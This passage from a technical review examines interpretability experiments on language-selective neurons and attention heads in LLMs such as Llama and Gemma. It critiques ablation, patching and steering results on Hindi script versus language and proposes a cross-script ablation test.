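| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Chosen by LAPE | 45.8 | 34.1 | 38.3 |
| Chosen at random | 42.5 | 31.7 | 36.0 |
| Chosen by contribution to predictions | 34.8 | 33.1 | 22.3 |

Removing the LAPE neurons did less damage than removing random ones in all three languages. The last row uses Le and Li's own method, which traces predictions back through the network to estimate how much each neuron contributed. Switching off the neurons it chose for Vietnamese reduced the Vietnamese score to about the level of guessing, but it also lowered the English score to 35.2%, so these neurons are not exclusive to Vietnamese.

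These results seem to conflict with those of Tang and colleagues, who made Llama 2's Chinese answers much worse by switching off its Chinese neurons. This may be because multiple-choice questions require the model to read Chinese but write very little of it, whereas Tang and colleagues graded written answers. LAPE neurons may matter mainly for writing, so a test of whether they follow script or language should cover both reading and writing.

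### Ways to intervene

**Zero ablation** sets a neuron's activation to zero at every token. It is simple, but if the activation is rarely near zero on normal text, some of the damage may come from giving later layers an unusual input.

**Mean replacement** sets a neuron to its average value on some other text. For example, a researcher can hold the Hindi neurons at their average value on English text while the model processes Hindi.

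**Activation patching** runs the model on two inputs, such as the same sentence in Devanagari and in Latin script, and copies an activation from one run into the other. *RomanLens* used it to transfer the concept "elephant" into a prompt about the sun.

**Steering** adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, which changes many coordinates at once.

Researchers often measure the effect with perplexity. For a text of *T* tokens, it is

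perplexity = exp(−(1/*T*) Σ ln P(token | earlier tokens)).

A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The perplexity ratio is the perplexity after the intervention divided by the perplexity before it. A ratio of 2 means the model gives each token, on (geometric) average, half the probability it did before.

*Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) reports that interventions on a language's neurons raised the average loss on that language by 1.82 to 3.37 nats. Loss in nats is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so these increases multiplied perplexity by about 6 to 29. Language neurons can therefore have very large effects under some methods of selection and intervention.

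### Replacing native-only and shared neurons

Verma and colleagues intervened on two groups of neurons from their romanization experiment: shared neurons, which appear on both the native and the romanized list, and native-only neurons. While a model processed Hindi, they held one group at its average English activation, in all layers at once. While it processed English, they used the Hindi averages. They did this for 100 FLORES+ sentences per language, all in normal script, and averaged the perplexity ratios.

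| Model | Text | Native-only neurons replaced | Shared neurons replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 1.50 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 0.31 | 1.05 |
| Llama-3-8B | English | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3-8B | Hindi | 7.74 | 1.06 |
| Gemma-2-2B | English | 5.21 | 0.90 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Hindi | 0.68 | 2.23 |

As a control, they intervened on random groups with the same number of neurons. In the Llama models, these gave ratios between 0.95 and 1.00, so ratios such as 0.31 and 7.74 are due to the choice of neurons.

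The native-only neurons had a larger effect than the shared neurons in both Llama models. In Gemma-2-2B, the native-only neurons had the larger effect for English, but the shared neurons did for Hindi. Verma and colleagues describe the effects of Gemma's shared neurons as smaller and more symmetric, which doesn't fit the Hindi ratio of 2.23.

The groups probably differ in size as well as in their response to script. By the earlier estimate, a language in Llama-3.2-1B has about 180 selected neurons, and about 36 of them are also on the romanized list. The native-only group would then have about 144 neurons, four times as many as the shared group. Even if every language neuron were equally important, replacing the native-only group would do more damage. Comparing equal-sized samples from the two groups would remove this problem.

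The English averages used as replacement values also differ from the Hindi ones in both script and language, so either difference could have caused the effect. Averages from romanized Hindi would change only the script, while those from Marathi, which is also written in Devanagari, would change only the language.

The English native-only neurons are a special case because they left the list even though the English text had not changed. The ratios of 1.50 and 5.21 suggest that the model relies on them to process English. But in Llama-3-8B the corresponding ratio is 0.82, so the effect is in the opposite direction.

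### Why perplexity can fall when the model fails

A ratio below 1 can mean either that the model has improved or that it has switched to a language it predicts more easily. Suppose a model writes Hindi with a perplexity of 20 and English with a perplexity of 6. If an intervention makes it answer in English, the ratio is 6/20, or 0.30, even though the user wanted Hindi.

Verma and colleagues inspected the outputs behind the 0.31 ratio and found that many switched from Hindi to fluent English. In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov and colleagues also describe "fallback" mechanisms that select a language when language neurons are progressively switched off.

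This explanation works only if Verma and colleagues measured perplexity on text that the model wrote after the intervention. If they scored the original Hindi sentences instead, a switch to English would make the Hindi words less likely and raise the ratio. They write that they measured perplexity on FLORES+ examples, which suggests the original sentences, but their explanation suggests the model's own text.

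Their figures also imply strangely high perplexities. When they replaced the native-only English neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, perplexity rose by 1,177 on average and the ratio was 1.498. The starting perplexity must therefore have been about

1,177 / 0.498 ≈ 2,360.

The other English results for this model imply nearly the same value. A model of this kind normally has a perplexity in the tens on ordinary English sentences, and lower on text it wrote itself, so the scoring was evidently unusual in some way. The ratios for the Llama models still show that the chosen neurons have more effect than random ones, but they are poor evidence of whether the model became better or worse at Hindi.

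In Llama-3-8B, replacing the native-only Hindi neurons raised perplexity by a factor of 7.74. Verma and colleagues also attribute this to the model switching languages, here to ones such as Bengali. If language switching can produce a perplexity ratio of either 0.31 or 7.74, counting the outputs in each language and each script would be more informative.

### Are script-invariant neurons the most important?

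In their main text, Verma and colleagues conclude that the neurons most important for generation are those that stay on the list when script or word order changes. Their results contradict this for script, since the native-only neurons had the larger effect in five of the six rows of the table above. In the appendix, they conclude the opposite, that script-related neurons matter most and neurons not tied to script are not causally important.

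The support for the claim in the main text comes mostly from the word-shuffling experiment, in which Verma and colleagues zero-ablated the neurons they had selected on both normal and shuffled text. The ratio for a random group of the same size is in brackets.

| Text | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.12 (0.95) | 0.93 (0.99) | 3.05 (0.31) |
| Hindi | 2.79 (1.06) | 4.35 (1.02) | 1.11 (0.95) |
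| French | 1.12 (1.03) | 0.96 (0.96) | 1.55 (0.95) |
| Chinese | 1.22 (0.96) | 1.24 (0.99) | 0.84 (0.15) |

Zeroing the neurons selected only on normal word order had a much smaller effect on Hindi in the Llama models, with ratios of 1.08 and 0.86. The neurons that are still selected when the words are shuffled are therefore important for Hindi in these models, but this does not show whether they would still be selected if the script changed.

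Most of the neurons that survive shuffling probably don't survive romanization. In Llama-3.2-1B, about 75% of a list survives shuffling, but only about 20% survives romanization. In a list of 180 neurons, 135 would survive shuffling and 144 would drop out after romanization, so at least 99 would do both. That is 73% of those that survive shuffling. The estimate is rough because the two experiments compared different sets of languages. Still, it suggests that the ratio of 2.79 is better evidence for the importance of script-bound neurons than of script-invariant ones.

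The outputs support the same conclusion. When these neurons were set to zero, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B sometimes changed script in the middle of a word. Gemma wrote मलेria for मलेरिया ("malaria") and 斯坦ford for 斯坦福 ("Stanford"). Verma and colleagues saw no mixing within words when they removed random neurons or those selected only on normal word order. They also note that Gemma's text remained fluent. The neurons therefore seem to help keep the output in one script. The paper gives selected examples but no counts, so it is unclear how common the mixing was.

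The Gemma ratios are less reliable because the random controls vary widely. Removing one random group reduced perplexity on Chinese to 15% of its normal value, while removing another more than tripled it. The English ratio of 3.05 is no more extreme than some ratios that random groups produced in other languages.

The very small *p*-values in the study do not solve this problem. For English in Gemma, the test gives *p* ≈ 10⁻⁸¹, which shows that the chosen neurons and one random group had consistently different effects across 100 sentences. It does not show that the chosen neurons would differ from most other random groups, because that would require comparing them with many matched random groups.

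### Steering the output script

Steering tests whether a researcher can change the script of a reply without changing its language. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues averaged each layer's hidden states over native-script and romanized sentences, then computed

*v* = (μ_Latin − μ_native) / |μ_Latin − μ_native|.

While the model generated its reply, they added α*v* to the hidden state in every layer, with a separate *v* for each layer. A larger α pushes the reply more strongly towards Latin script, and subtracting *v* pushes it towards the native script.

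In Llama 3.1 8B, steering at a moderate strength (α = 0.25) changed the script of most Hindi replies in both directions. Switching from Latin to Devanagari was easier and worked almost every time at lower strengths. In one example, when asked in Devanagari how to improve time-management skills, the steered model answered in romanized Hindi with sensible advice, such as writing down the day's goals.

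The researchers then averaged the Hindi and Arabic vectors and applied the averaged vector to other languages. This usually moved text in Cyrillic, Greek, Thai and other scripts into Latin letters. The reverse vector was less predictable in languages that already use Latin letters. It sometimes moved Polish towards Cyrillic, Indonesian towards Thai script and French towards Arabic script. The vector therefore seems to separate Latin from non-Latin writing rather than encode any particular script.

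Shim and colleagues steered Whisper by adding a script vector at each step of the transcription, and found that this could also produce Italian in Cyrillic and Japanese in Latin letters. These pairings are rare in normal text, which suggests that a model can apply a script to a language without having learned the pairing from many examples.

These experiments show that script can change while the language stays the same, at least in some outputs. They do not show which neurons are responsible, because the vector changes the whole hidden state.

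### Five attention heads that can switch the script

Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues next looked for attention heads that control the output script. The heads in an attention block work in parallel, and each gathers information from earlier positions in its own way. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in total.

They ran the model on 50 pairs of native-script and romanized sentences. For each head, they copied its output at the last token from one run into the other and recorded the change in

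*m* = ln Σ_native exp(*z*) − ln Σ_Latin exp(*z*).

Here *z* is the model's score for a possible next token. The first sum covers tokens that begin with a native-script character, and the second those that begin with a Latin letter. The margin *m* is the logarithm of the odds that the next token will be in native script rather than Latin. Raising *m* by 2 multiplies those odds by about 7.4.

Copying native-script activations into a romanized run had large effects for a few late heads. The top five for Hindi are in layers 20, 24, 26 and 30, with two in layer 30. Copying in the opposite direction had small effects for many heads, and none stood out.

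The researchers then patched these five heads while the model answered 70 new prompts. They patched the heads either only at the first token of the reply or throughout the reply.

| Change of script | Patched at the first token | Patched throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Latin to Devanagari | 36% | 100% |
| Devanagari to Latin | 4% | 77% |

Patching five random heads or the five lowest-ranked heads never changed the script, and patching only the top two or three almost never did. The gap between the two columns shows that the heads influence the script throughout a reply, not only at the start.

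Patching shows that the right signal in these heads is enough to change the script, but the model can often stay in the prompt's script without them. When the researchers set the top ten heads to zero on Devanagari prompts, only 20% of the replies switched to Latin letters. The rest stayed in Devanagari, so other parts of the model can compensate. On romanized prompts, zeroing the heads never caused a switch to Devanagari. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues take this as a sign that Latin script is the model's default.

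### Do the heads change the language too?

Heads identified on Hindi or Arabic also changed the script in most tests on Russian, Marathi, Urdu, Greek and Japanese. Random heads had almost no effect. The activations used for each language came from its own pairs of native-script and romanized prompts. As with Hindi, switching to Latin letters was less reliable than switching from Latin letters to the native script.

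In two examples, the researchers patched ten heads identified on Arabic and asked the model in Russian to write a short poem. When the request was in Cyrillic, the model wrote Russian verse in Latin letters, including *mechta, kak zvezda v nochi* ("a dream, like a star in the night"). When the request was romanized, it wrote a Russian poem in Cyrillic. Both times the script changed and the language stayed the same, even though Arabic is unrelated to Russian.

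The Marathi examples are different because patching changed the language as well as the script. When a Marathi request for a short story was written in Devanagari, the model normally replied in Marathi. After patching, it replied in Hindi in Latin letters, with phrases such as *Uska naam Ravi tha* ("His name was Ravi"). When the request was romanized, the model replied in romanized Hindi even without patching, and patching changed the reply to mostly Marathi in Devanagari.

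The model may have seen much more romanized Hindi than romanized Marathi, so pushing it towards Latin letters may also push it towards Hindi. The researchers identified scripts in these tests by their Unicode characters, so both Marathi examples would count as successes. Counting the replies that stayed in the same language would show how often script and language change together.

These heads control which script the model writes in. The experiments do not show that the heads help the model read a script, and they provide little evidence about language neurons. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues explicitly leave open the possibility that feed-forward neurons, including the language-selective ones, compute signals that the heads then use.

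To test this idea, a researcher could switch off the Hindi neurons in earlier layers and check whether the five heads' outputs change. If they do, the researcher could then restore those outputs to their normal values while leaving the neurons off. If the model returns to Devanagari, the neurons influence the script at least partly through these heads.

### The cross-script ablation

The most direct test of what language neurons control is to identify them using Hindi text in one script, then switch them off while the model uses Hindi in the other script. Verma and colleagues report no intervention on romanized text, and no other published study appears to have run this test.

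The first half uses neurons selected on Hindi in Devanagari. A researcher switches them off while the model processes Hindi in Devanagari, romanized Hindi and Marathi in Devanagari. Each hypothesis about the neurons predicts a different result:

| What the neurons support | Hindi, Devanagari | Hindi, Latin | Marathi, Devanagari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi in any script | worse | worse | little change |
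| Devanagari in any language | worse | little change | worse |
| Particular Hindi spellings, or only Hindi in Devanagari | worse | little change | little change |
| Several Indian languages in any script | worse | worse | worse |
| Nothing the model needs | little change | little change | little change |

The second half uses neurons selected on romanized Hindi. If they support Hindi in any script, switching them off should also harm Hindi in Devanagari. If they support Latin script, switching them off should harm English and romanized Marathi but leave Hindi and Marathi in Devanagari largely unaffected. If they support only romanized Hindi, switching them off should harm only romanized Hindi.

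Reading and writing need separate tasks. To test reading, the model can translate Hindi from either script into English, so the output is always in the same script. To test writing, it can translate English into Hindi when told which script to use. The researcher should record the language and the script of each reply separately.

In the writing task, the type of error helps show whether the neurons select the script or the language. If the model is asked for Hindi in Devanagari, switching off neurons that select the script should often produce Hindi in Latin letters. Switching off neurons that select the language should more often produce another language, such as English or Marathi, which is also written in Devanagari.

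Mean replacement makes the comparison more precise. While the model processes Hindi in Devanagari, the researcher can set the neurons to their average activation on romanized Hindi, which changes the signal for script but not language, or on Marathi in Devanagari, which changes the signal for language but not script. If only the first replacement impairs the model's performance, the model relies on these neurons for information about script.

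A fixed set of human-written sentences avoids the ambiguity of a perplexity ratio below 1. From the loss per word, a researcher can then calculate how much of the damage carries over to the second script:

carry-over = (*D*_Latin − *R*_Latin) / (*D*_Devanagari − *R*_Devanagari)

where *D* is the increase in loss on Hindi when the chosen neurons are off, and *R* is the average increase for random groups. Suppose the loss rises by 0.60 nats per word in Devanagari and 0.45 in Latin script, and random groups raise it by 0.05 in both. The carry-over is 0.40 / 0.55, or 73%. If the loss on Marathi rises by only 0.10, these neurons mainly support Hindi in both scripts.

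If the model barely handles romanized Hindi, switching off neurons can't make its performance much worse, so the carry-over will be low whatever the neurons do. Russian in Gemma-2-9B is therefore a better first case, because the model handles both the Cyrillic and romanized versions well. Bulgarian can serve as the second language in Cyrillic.

A small effect would also need a follow-up, because other neurons may compensate, as other parts of Llama did when the researchers zeroed the script-switching heads. A researcher could switch off increasingly larger groups of neurons and compare the damage in the two scripts at each size. If Cyrillic Russian gets steadily worse while romanized Russian changes no more than it does with random groups, the neurons are tied to the written form.
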